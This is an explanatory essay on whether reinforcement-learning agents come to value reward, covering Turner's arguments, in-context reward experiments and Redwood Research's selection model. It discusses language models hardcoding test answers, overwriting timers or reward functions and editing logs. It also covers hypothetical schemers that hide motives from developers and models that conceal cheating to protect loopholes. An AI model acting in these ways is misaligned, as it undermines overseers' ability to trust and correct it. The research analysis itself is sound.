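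A policy like this has no standing preference for a high return. If the operator enters a low target, it may imitate mediocre play, and if the target is far above anything in the recordings, training gives it little guidance. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes shifting the target by adding a constant to every return in the policy's recent history without changing the observations or actions. This also tests whether the number itself affects the policy's behaviour. If the shift works as intended, the number does affect behaviour, but only in the way a thermostat setting affects a heating system.

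A high target can even lower the average return. If the operator asks for 4 points in the earlier choice between a sure 2.5 and an even chance of 4 or 0, the policy gambles, because only players who gambled in the recordings ever got 4. It then averages 2 points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average. The survey also reports that a much simpler network matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, as long as it too received a target return. Decision Transformer's performance on these tasks therefore seems to come mostly from the conditioning rather than the transformer design.

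### Language models that see their past scores

Language models can also receive reward numbers in their prompts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task, scored its answer with a number, and asked again with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The model's answers improved as these accumulated, even when the same model supplied the scores. The team concluded that the model was optimizing the reward during use, with no change to its parameters.

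Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the scores a model saw. They had Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, repeatedly attempt tasks from two sets of programming problems and a text-based simulation of school science. The model saw its earlier attempts with true scores, flipped scores (the best attempts got the lowest numbers), random scores, or no scores. In all four conditions, it did clearly better than when it saw no earlier attempts. Random scores and no scores worked about as well as true ones, and flipped scores were only slightly worse on the programming problems.

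In a second experiment, six models saw the same five earlier attempts at each programming problem. Only the scores differed, and they were either true, flipped or random. In 147 of the 360 pairings of a model with a problem, the model did better with earlier attempts than without them. In only 14 of those 147 did it do better with true scores than with both flipped and random ones.

Kwon and colleagues also counted how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a program from its prompt. Without scores, it repeated the worst program 3.1% of the time and the best 1.8% of the time. With true scores, the rates were 2.5% and 3.0%. With false scores on these programs, they were 3.0% and 1.6%. The scores therefore had some effect, but a program's presence in the prompt mattered far more than its score.

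Earlier work had found nearly the opposite. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to sort short texts, such as bank customers' questions, into as many as 150 categories, and told them in words after each guess whether it was right. With this feedback, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6% to 72%. The gains almost disappeared when the researchers removed or reversed the feedback, although one version of the method still worked when 10% of the feedback was false.

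The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model given a programming problem already knows a lot about what a good solution looks like, so an earlier attempt may help it whatever the score. A model choosing among 77 categories of bank question has much less to go on, and it can use the feedback to see which of its guesses to copy. Monea and colleagues also got their best results by putting only the correct guesses in the prompt, so some of the learning came from a filter outside the model. When the prompt included the wrong guesses too, the simplest version of the method failed.

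Few experiments appear to have falsified a reward input. The recent ones by Sasnauskas and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues changed numbers in a record of past attempts, not digits on a game screen, and neither offered the agent a high number that it knew to be worthless. When Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores, Qwen-3.5-9B copied the bad programs with high numbers only slightly more often. This is evidence against a strong desire for high scores, which should have led to much more copying. The small shift could equally come from a model that treats a score as weak evidence of which program works.

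## Does training make an agent value the reward signal?

All of these experiments examined networks after training. Alex Turner, a researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, considered what training is likely to produce. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that an agent trained with rewards will probably not end up caring mainly about reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose getting the reward for eating pizza without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. In the maze, a reward optimizer would pull the lever on the reward channel and leave the gem. The definition covers only choices, so an agent can meet it even if nothing inside the agent represents reward or searches for ways to raise it.

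### The pizza argument

Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions behind that bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were probably about how nice it would be to see the friends, how close the pizza shop was, and when to lift the slice. None of them concerned reward, so the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza without becoming more interested in reward.

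Suppose the person had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward circuitry. The reward would then strengthen thoughts about reward, and after many such meals the person might start seeking reward for its own sake. But they also had to think about where the shop was, so the reward would strengthen some ordinary thoughts about the world too.

Turner's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

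1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so that they run more readily in similar situations.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task and the agent's surroundings, and not reward.
3. Later updates build on earlier ones, because a network learns most easily along the lines of concepts it already has. An animal that already runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from all large furry animals after a fright from a bear.
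4. The agent therefore comes to value the task, or something that went along with it in training, and cares about reward only weakly.

Turner also gives a reason why an agent like this would stay as it is. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner suggests calling the button's effect a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes people imagine something pleasant. The robot later learns that pressing the button itself would make it press the button more often in future. If it values tidiness, it has a reason to avoid the button, because a robot that spends its time pressing a button puts away less rubbish. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading (stimulating their own reward system directly) for the same reason. They care about things like their dogs, and they can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring.

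The comparison with humans is less clear than this suggests. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure and reward were the same, this would make most people reward optimizers about pizza. Turner doubts that they are the same but doesn't know how they are related in the brain.

### Training can build what was not there

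An Atari agent starts as a network with random weights. At first it has no computations about the aliens in its game for reward to strengthen, but it has some by the end of training. Reward must therefore do more than strengthen existing computations. If training can create computations about aliens, perhaps it can also create computations about reward.

Turner accepted part of this in November 2022 and revised the essay. The revised version describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. It also claims, more modestly, that the most direct way to get a reward optimizer seems to be to start with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

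The remaining argument is about which computations training is likely to build. A network that has to find its way out of a maze must tell exits from walls, because the right move depends on the difference. But it can choose every move correctly without predicting the reward that the training computer is about to record. Even the CoinRun agent, whose network did forecast reward, did not use the forecast to choose its actions.

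### Blue walls and pretrained models

An agent early in training might think "putting the rubbish away will lead to reward", and receiving the reward might strengthen that thought. Turner replied in 2022 that if the room had blue walls, the agent could equally well think "putting the rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue", yet nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls.

The comparison is weak because wall colours change from one training task to the next, while every task has a reward. If an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, both could strengthen thoughts about reward, but only the mazes strengthen its skill at mazes. Turner noticed this too, and answered that such training favours the motive of simply doing the rewarded activities just as much as it favours valuing reward.

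*Physics of RL* (2026) formalizes the point about varied tasks in a toy model. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or uses a skill specific to that task. The model tracks how common each approach is, how well it works and how fast it improves. On a single task, reasoning about reward can take over if it works better from the start, or if it starts out no better but improves faster.

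A simplified example shows how the outcome depends on when the specific skill catches up. Suppose the agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% when it uses the specific skill. Suppose each round of training also multiplies the odds of reasoning about reward by the ratio of the two success rates, which starts at 1.5. If that ratio stays the same, the agent reasons about reward in about 57% of its attempts after 12 rounds. If the two success rates become equal after 5 rounds, the share stops growing at about 7%.

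When an agent trains on many tasks, what it learns on one can help on others. If reasoning about reward transfers at least as well as task-specific skills and starts with some advantage on average, more varied training makes it more likely to dominate. In the model's simulations, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward came to dominate once training was varied enough. These results depend on assumptions that nobody has yet checked on real networks, and *Physics of RL* itself calls some of them unrealistic. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers to many tasks but has nothing to do with reward.

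A second toy model, in Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026), is relevant to Turner's premise that later updates build on earlier ones. Geodesic describes a rich-get-richer effect, where a model's final solution can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. This fits the premise, but it makes the conclusion depend on where the agent starts.

Unlike an Atari agent, a language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, including text about AI systems that want reward. It can therefore already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and rewards can strengthen them. In the 2022 essay, Turner wrote that the analysis did not yet cover pretrained models. In 2025 Turner withdrew the reply about blue walls for this reason, writing that it came from thinking mostly about robots and not understanding language models well enough.

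### A button that never fails

Turner sometimes reasons about a simple case, where the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal. Real rewards are less exact. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 1 in 99.5% of episodes, because the detector sometimes fails, while pressing a button always earns 1. Pressing the button earns reward more reliably than finishing the task, so it seems training should favour the button.

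How much it does so depends on how often the agent presses the button. Let p be the probability that it goes for the button and 1 − p the probability that it does the task. For a policy with one adjustable number per action, the policy gradient pushes toward the button by an average of

p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.995)

before the learning rate is applied. At p = 0.5 this comes to 0.00125. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.000005, or 250 times weaker, and if the agent never presses the button there is no push at all. If a clumsy press usually costs reward, the agent may learn to leave the button alone long before it learns to use it well.

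Turner accepts that an agent which presses the button early, while exploring, will become more likely to press it again. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands its effects, much as parents keep cocaine out of the crib. By then, Turner argues, the agent will value something else and will not want to press it.

Critics answer that reward and task routinely diverge, not only when an agent finds a remote reward button. When people grade a language model's answers, the one they like best often differs a little from the one that does the task best. The model already gives both kinds of answer fairly often, so small differences in grade can add up over many updates. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on human grades will value the task exactly as its designers intended. It's a weaker reason to expect the model to value the reward number, because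 the answers that please the grader also raise the number, so training can't favor a motive to do one over a motive to do the other.

### Agents that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE (the basic algorithm described at the start) and PPO (a popular refinement of it). Critics object that this leaves out the agents that matter most, model-based agents that plan ahead. These agents pursue predicted reward by design, regardless of their early updates.

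Mathematicians have proved that some methods will find the best policy for any reward function, under certain conditions. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back to the situations that lead there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is 50 steps away adds about 5 to the value of the agent's current situation. If nothing nearby is worth that much, the agent sets off to get the distant reward. Turner's example of such a reward is a drug on the other side of the world.

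Turner thinks these proofs have no bearing on real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. An agent that explores sensibly may never try the drug and so never come to want it. This argument is convincing for agents that learn only by trying things, but a planner with an accurate model can predict the drug's reward without trying it.

Turner agrees that reward is the goal of AIXI, a theoretical planner that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. This would take unlimited computing power. Turner does not expect the same of programs that search ahead but use a trained network to judge the positions they reach, as AlphaGo partly does. Turner suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the agent's computation comes from search when it chooses an action.

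The behaviour of Go programs partly supports the critics. Programs that search for a win, with no credit for a larger margin, give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. So they do what the reward function rewards, even when that conflicts with capturing territory, which usually goes along with winning.

A Go program applies its reward function to imagined board positions. Its model includes stones and moves but not the computer that stores the reward, so it could never choose reward without a win. It optimizes the reward function, but it isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. To be one, a planner would need a model that includes its own reward channel, and it would have to value reward obtained by interfering with that channel as much as any other reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly argues that an agent can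 plan ahead without treating the grading process as part of the world to be changed, and vice versa.

Policy-gradient methods don't rule out planning either. They can train networks such as RL², which adapt to new rewards without further weight updates. Language models may also learn to plan, since they train on text written by people who plan. Turner's note therefore identifies which training algorithm the essay covers, but we can't infer from the algorithm alone how the resulting network makes its choices.

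### When researchers choose the method

Researchers also choose between training methods, and they tend to keep those that reach high reward efficiently on many kinds of tasks. One could therefore argue that the field is searching for ways to build reward maximizers, and that an agent trained with a simple method, like the one in CoinRun, is weak evidence of what better methods will produce.

Turner's answer to arguments from selection applies here too. If reaching the goal always earns the reward, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. A researcher who compares methods by their scores on the original CoinRun levels cannot favour agents that want the coin over agents that run right. Testing on more varied tasks would separate some of these goals, but singling out reward optimizers would still require something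 like the lever on the maze's reward channel.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

By 2025, language models had a reputation for cheating on programming tasks. When asked to write a function that passes a set of tests, a model would sometimes write the expected answers into the code. Developers called this "reward hacking", and readers asked Turner whether the behavior showed that reward was the optimization target after all. Turner replied in December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

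According to Turner, the problem began with a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. In reward optimization, an agent tries to raise the reward number as an end in itself. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store, or search for the strange input that its reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, the agent finds an unintended solution that earns more reward, such as writing the test answers into the code.

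Turner describes what people have observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming", and therefore not evidence against an essay about reward optimization. In a comment on OpenAI's research, Turner similarly held that the model was optimizing for things like passing the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also treats hardcoding test answers as a learned habit, distinct from pursuing reward.

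Commenters on the forum version of Turner's 2025 essay discussed a case that is harder to classify. A model was asked to make a function run faster, and it overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. One commenter thought this looked more like reward optimization. Another suggested tracing the chain of causes from the program to the timer, the reward function, the reward signal and finally the update. The timer supplies input to the reward function, much as a camera would, so the model tampered with that input and not with the reward signal itself.

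That is a fair description of the code, but it is weak evidence about the model's motive. Changing the inputs to a reward function usually counts as reward tampering, and a model could do it only because it wanted a low time. If the programmer had put the timing code inside the reward function, the model might have made the same edit for the same reason, and the edit would have changed the reward function itself.

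Commenters also disagreed about whether the distinction matters. One argued that the two kinds of agent would behave alike except in the rare case where an agent could overwrite its own reward, and that after release there would usually be no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that future models may keep learning and receiving rewards after release. On that view, developers who expect real reward optimizers should worry less about which goal the agent learned and more about protecting the reward function. A third took a middle position, suggesting that OpenAI's o3 model wants to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, but would not seize its own reward if it could.

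### What "to get higher reward" can mean

Language models can write out their reasoning, and some have written that they want a high reward. It's tempting to take this as a confession. Turner lists four things a model might mean when it writes something like "To get higher reward, I should do X":

- It may be using "reward" loosely, as shorthand for doing well.
- It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems often talk about reward.
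- It may want reward as a means to something else.
- It may value reward for its own sake, which is the possibility the 2022 essay argued against.

The four explanations predict different behavior, even though the words are the same in each case. A model that uses "reward" loosely should turn down a high reward for work it has not done. If the phrase comes from stories about AI, it should be rarer in a model trained without those stories. A model that wants reward as a means to another goal should stop pursuing it once it no longer helps with that goal. Only a model that values reward for its own sake should keep choosing it when the task is undone and nothing else depends on the reward.

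Turner knows of no experiments on reward optimization without tampering, and says researchers have no reliable way to find out why a model took a given action. The observed cheating therefore does not show whether models are pursuing reward or only gaming the specification.

### Turner's prediction

In the 2025 essay, Turner considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, training data contains many stories in which clever AI systems crave reward, and models may come to behave like those systems because they identify themselves as clever AI systems. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritize reward just by telling it to, or by training it on examples produced under that instruction. Third, models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

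Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimizer spontaneously. The prediction fails if someone publishes a credible result in which a system trained with reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied kinds of task.
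- The behaviour came from standard training. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

A second, stricter prediction is that the stories about AI cause the behaviour. It fails only if the first prediction fails and researchers also show that the stories don't explain the behaviour. They could do this by finding the behaviour in a model that never read about AI, showing that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from the model, or tracing it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

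These conditions are stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that never interfered with the reward process but always took unearned reward when someone offered it would fit the definition without counting against the prediction. A model that chose reward over the task only when programming would not count against the prediction either, because the choice has to hold across varied tasks. So if the prediction comes true, it will rule out an extreme kind of reward optimizer, but milder kinds could still exist.

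### Which claims survive

The claim that reward is not by definition an agent's goal has held up well. The CoinRun agent, which ran right instead of going to the coin, is enough to prove it. Turner thinks the claim still needs defending, and describes a workshop talk in which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio seemed to present reward maximization as the default result of reinforcement learning. The training process does look for policies with high reward, but the trained policy need not pursue reward. A commenter under the 2022 essay suspected that Bengio meant the first claim and Turner the second.

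Turner's other theoretical claim, that reward functions don't represent goals, was too strong at first. In the forum text, Turner calls reward "not an optimization target at all", but a planner that ranks futures by predicted reward is using the reward function as its goal. The version on Turner's site replaces this with the much more defensible claim that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI".

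It is still unclear whether trained agents will pursue reward. The forum version of the 2025 essay says that language models are not trying to maximize their reward signals, while the version on Turner's site qualifies this with "As best we can tell". Olli Järviniemi, who praised the 2022 essay in a review, accepts its point about definitions but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Järviniemi counts a model's cheating on unit tests as an example, but is unsure how strategic such behaviour will become.

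Turner's argument is still a good reason to expect goals other than reward in a network that starts from random numbers and never reaches its reward button in training. The argument no longer works for language models, because they may think about reward from the start, and those thoughts could grow if later updates build on early ones. Turner's main remaining evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

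## Which targets training selects for

Turner's argument depends on what an agent is thinking about when rewards first arrive. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research instead take each goal an agent might have and work out whether acting on it would lead training to keep that goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris call any computation in the network that affects its actions a "cognitive pattern". An example they take from Turner is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab when there is rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the action probabilities would change if someone removed it, and training selects a pattern when training increases that influence. They call a pattern a motivation, or an X-seeker, if it favours whichever actions the agent expects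 to lead to an outcome X. The label describes how the agent behaves and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for wanting. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

### From an action to influence in deployment

Their main case is a model that learns to program by reinforcement learning. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a network trained to grade answers. With two steps added from the mechanics of training (the return and the weight update), the chain of causes runs like this:

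action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → return → weight update → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

Deployment is the period when the model does useful work, inside or outside the company. "Influence in deployment" means only that the pattern still shapes the model's behaviour during that period, not that the model has power over anyone. Passing a test also has effects outside the chain. It raises the reward number stored in the log files and may raise a displayed score, but neither affects the weight update.

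To judge a motive, one finds its place on this chain and asks whether an agent that pursued it would also increase the motive's own influence:

| What the agent values | Place on the chain | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the correct tests | Before the reward | Reinforces it, but less than a motive that also covers faulty tests and the reward model |
| Reward or return | Just before the weight update | Reinforces it as much as possible, or nearly so |
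| Influence in deployment | Just after the weight update | Reinforces it as much as possible, if the agent knows how training works |
| A long-run goal that requires influence | At the far end | Reinforces it if the agent plans well enough to earn reward as a means |
| The logged reward or a displayed score | On a side branch | Reinforces it only while the agent raises the number by doing what earns reward |

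As the first row shows, the developer's intended goal is often at a disadvantage because some faulty tests reject correct code. On those tests, an agent that only wants correct code gets less reward than one that wants to pass every test.

### The log file and the counter

If an agent values the reward recorded in the log but can't edit the log, it can raise the recorded reward only by passing more tests, which also raises the reward used in training. The training algorithm then reinforces this agent exactly as it would reinforce one that valued the training reward.

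Now suppose the agent can edit the log. It has time either to fix one more failing test, for a reward of 9, or to write 100 in the log, which leaves the reward at 8. If it does each half the time, an accurate forecast of its return is 8.5. The return minus the forecast is +0.5 for fixing the test and −0.5 for editing the log. The policy gradient therefore makes editing less likely, even though the log shows 100. If editing took no time, the agent could fix the test and earn 9 whether or not it edited the log, so training would make editing neither more nor less likely.

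Redwood Research describes the reverse case, in which an agent values the number used in the weight update. This agent would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward, and training would reinforce that behavior.

The counter in the maze works like the log. If training includes no lever that raises the counter, an agent that values the displayed score collects gems, and training reinforces it. If the lever is there, pulling it adds 5 to the counter but the agent misses 3 points of reward, so training makes pulling less likely. But the agent might learn only to avoid that lever, and later raise the counter another way.

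This result depends on how the reward is computed. If the reward is read from the display, as with the Seaquest network, the display affects the reward, so training reinforces changing the digits.

Mallen and Shlegeris sum up the principle as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". They add that the correlation has to hold even when the agent is seeking the correlate. For example, the logged reward and the training reward are perfectly correlated until the agent edits one of them.

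### Reward on the episode, return on the action, influence in deployment

Reward is only one of the targets close to the weight update. In *Fitness-Seekers*, the essay Mallen wrote for Redwood Research in January 2026, the wider family includes these idealized cases:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses actions that raise the reward for the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action to raise the return that follows that action, and does not care how much the other actions in the episode are reinforced.
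- A deployment-influence seeker wants to go on shaping what the model does in deployment, and will give up reward for that.

An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward, which may not be the same as one conversation. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the report is a separate episode. Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an episode* (2023) similarly defines an episode as the span of time over which training updates are directly sensitive to consequences.

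Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, a final reward of 10 gives every action a return of 10, so the first two seekers behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last three actions would have returns of 8.1, 9 and 10. In an episode of fixed length, the best action at each step would still be the one that raises the final reward the most.

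The return and the reward on the episode can favor different choices when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent can earn either 3 points now and 4 at the next step, or 5 now and 1 at the next step. If reward on the episode means the undiscounted total, the options are worth 7 and 6, so the episode seeker takes the first. The returns are 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the return seeker takes the second.

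Discounting of this kind doesn't create conflict between the actions in an episode, because the later choices that maximize an earlier step's return also maximize the later steps' returns. Actions can conflict only when they are judged by different standards. For example, if a developer adds a separate approval mark to each action's return, an action that improves its own mark might increase its own return while reducing another action's.

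According to Redwood Research, training favours the return seeker in such conflicts because return "screens off" selection from reward. This means that once we know an action's return, knowing its reward as well doesn't help us predict the action's weight in the policy-gradient update. The reward r_t affects the update only as part of the return G_t. With γ at 1, an action that brings 5 points at once and nothing later gets the same weight as an action that brings nothing at once and 5 points later.

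This is exact only for the basic algorithm. PPO, a popular refinement, limits how far one training step can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%, so beyond some point extra return adds no extra reinforcement. As a simplified example, suppose that point is 3, and the agent can take a sure return of 3 or an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble's average return is 5, so a return seeker takes it. But with returns capped at 3, the gamble averages only 1.5, so training favours an agent that takes the sure 3. That agent could be seeking influence directly, or it could care less about very large returns.

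Another common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt that earned 6 while the others averaged 8 would become less likely. If it sabotaged the others so that they averaged 2, the same reward of 6 would make it more likely. The method therefore selects for doing better than the other attempts, which usually, but not always, means earning more reward.

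Deployment depends on more than reward, because developers test models before release and may retrain or discard one that behaves badly. Suppose they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-on-the-episode seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency, while a deployment-influence seeker refuses in order to stay in use. Once such tests affect which models are deployed, reward-seeking is no longer the motive that selection favors most.

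### What selection leaves open

Mallen stresses in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) that the fittest motives all lead to the same behaviour in training. Selection therefore can't determine which of them an agent ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, where the evidence is fitness and the prior is everything else that makes a motive likely to form. They also do not expect training to reach the fittest behaviour, because it does not optimize hard enough. Many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

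Simplicity is part of this prior. A single goal that works on every task may take fewer parameters than a separate goal for each. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers, which pursue reward or deployment as a means to a long-run goal. A schemer must also reason about when to stop pursuing reward. If training never exercises that reasoning, it may degrade and leave an agent that values reward for its own sake.

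There are far more possible long-run goals than kinds of fitness-seeking, and some people take this as a reason to expect schemers. A commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. That objection seems right, and nobody knows this yet.

For language models, pretraining text may matter more than simplicity. People usually write about an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one thing. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that a model that starts to pursue reward may therefore pursue it for every copy with the same weights, including in future episodes. If episodes never affect one another, training is unlikely to correct this, because a model that pursues reward only for itself in the current episode can earn the same reward.

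When episodes do interact, the broad motive can reduce a model's reward. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and will earn reward for admitting it in a separate report. A model that pursues reward only in the current episode will confess, but one that pursues reward across episodes may keep quiet so that the developers don't close the loophole, and so lose the reward for confessing. Training may then narrow the motive, or teach the model to hide it until training is over.

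For near-future models that do pursue reward, the essay assigns a 55% probability to the narrow motive, 25% to a broad motive that the model protects in this way, and 20% to a broad motive that it doesn't protect this way. These are rough personal estimates, and they are conditional on reward-seeking, so they don't measure how likely it is.

Pretraining can also favour the goal the developers intended, if the model has read a lot about how it should behave. Such a model can adapt to a flawed reward without coming to value it. Suppose it loses reward for refusing to hardcode the answer that a faulty test expects. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the update might change the model's beliefs but not its goal, so that it now thinks the developers want hardcoded answers. In training it would look like an agent that wants reward. But it would stop hardcoding answers if the developers convinced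 it that they didn't want them, whereas a reward seeker would stop only if it expected to lose reward.

### When the agent can see its reward

Like Ringer, Vladimir Mikulik argues in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that a policy cannot pursue reward because the policy has no direct access to it. Mikulik compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants. Most people don't want as many descendants as possible, or far more would donate eggs and sperm.

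A commenter under the essay asked what would happen if the agent could see its reward during training, and imagined a small light in the corner of a person's vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness while they were evolving, so evolution could hardly make them care about it directly. If they had seen the light, they might have come to want what it showed, and later discovered that a physical process was calculating it. Similarly, an agent that sees its reward would be more likely to develop goals aimed at reward, and so to tamper with the machinery that produces it.

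The commenter thought that even with the light, the agent would still have to plan its way through difficult tasks unless rewards came often and guided each step, although it would probably be better at judging which plans were promising. Hubinger responded by publishing the proposal to show an agent its reward and then alter the number. Another commenter on that proposal likewise concluded that agents without direct access to their rewards seem less likely to become reward maximizers.

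Training doesn't favor pursuing the reward just because the agent can see it. In a maze without levers, an agent that wants gems and an agent that wants the light to come on behave identically, so training reinforces both equally. But wanting the light could be easier to learn, because the light is a ready-made signal that accompanies success on every task. This is plausible but untested, even in agents such as RL² that receive their rewards as inputs.

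It is also unclear what an agent that is shown its reward during training would value. The light is a copy of the reward, so it is on a side branch of the chain, like the log file. A person who wanted only to see the light could wire it to a battery and have no children. Evolution would select against that, just as training selects against editing the log when doing so reduces reward. An agent that valued the reward signal would ignore the light's wiring and target the calculation that produces the reward. Showing an agent its reward could therefore produce an agent that values the display instead of the reward signal.

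The argument applies less directly to language models. In the discussion of the light, a commenter noted that reward often arrives only when the episode is over, which is too late to show it to the agent. The commenter suggested joining several episodes so the agent would see earlier rewards during later episodes, much as RL² does. A language model that gets one reward at the end of each separate task sees no number while it works. If it comes to value reward, it must get the idea from its training text or from working out how its answers are graded.

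### Many narrow motives can fit as well

The third family of fittest motives, alongside fitness-seekers and schemers, is what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a mixture of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. A programming agent might want to pass whatever tests it sees and also to satisfy the reward model, without caring about the reward that results. Each motive only has to match reward in the situations where it applies. Some parts of the mixture may be fixed habits rather than goals. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, an agent could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward.

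The usual reply is that a kludge does badly on new kinds of tasks. If the agent has no suitable habit but can work out what would earn reward, each success strengthens the more general motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with language models, which mostly learn general patterns because those help with more text than any memorized passage. A commenter answered that larger models also seem to memorize a growing share of their training documents word for word. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that developers may use only a few reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough.

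A model that seeks reward in general also needs the skills specific to each task. It can know that a grader rewards correct proofs and still be unable to write one. A commenter on *Physics of RL* argued that if reward-seeking adds nothing to those skills, a network would do better to put its capacity into the skills themselves. This objection is strong when the task makes the right answer clear, but weaker when the grader's preferences differ from the stated task, because thinking about the grader then earns reward that skill at the task would miss.

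The definition of a motivation is also loose enough to fit any behaviour. One can describe any network as a collection of seekers, each of which wants exactly the action the network takes in a particular situation. Mallen and Shlegeris see this as an advantage, because it lets them treat goals and habits the same way. But it means the predictions have to come from the prior, about which little is known.

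The order in which an agent tries behaviors can also matter. Suppose an agent tries a way of cheating early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again. A subtler version might have earned more reward later, but training cannot reinforce what the agent never does. The chain of causes would then have to cover the whole history of training instead of one episode, and the two authors say their model would not be very helpful if motives form mostly in this way.

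Mallen later clarified that the biggest omission is reflection. An agent that thinks about its goals may change them, and Mallen allows that this could be the main cause of what AI systems want. Culture, as well as natural selection, has heavily shaped human motives. Mallen expects something similar in AI once models can stay coherent over long periods, share memories and keep learning in deployment, so they may drop or replace motives that training selected.

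## The reward channel and the incentive to tamper with it

Arguments about selection concern which motives training would keep. An older line of theory is about what an agent that already pursues reward well would do if it could reach the machinery that produces the reward. In the maze, this agent would pull the lever on the reward channel. But a designer can slightly change what the agent maximizes so that it plans just as well and has no incentive to pull the lever.

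*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and three co-authors at DeepMind, examines in detail when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning a means to something else. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Everitt and his co-authors draw each problem as a causal influence diagram to find such goals.

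### Paths in a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the arrow's source when it makes that decision.

In a diagram of the maze, an arrow runs from the agent's move to the gems it picks up, and another from the gems to the reward. A third arrow runs from the move to the counter, because the agent can pull the lever that adds 5 to it. No arrow leads from the counter to the reward.

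For problems with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs through it:

decision → X → utility

The gems are on such a path and the counter is not, so an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to control the counter. If the reward came from the display, as with the Seaquest network, the counter would be on such a path too.

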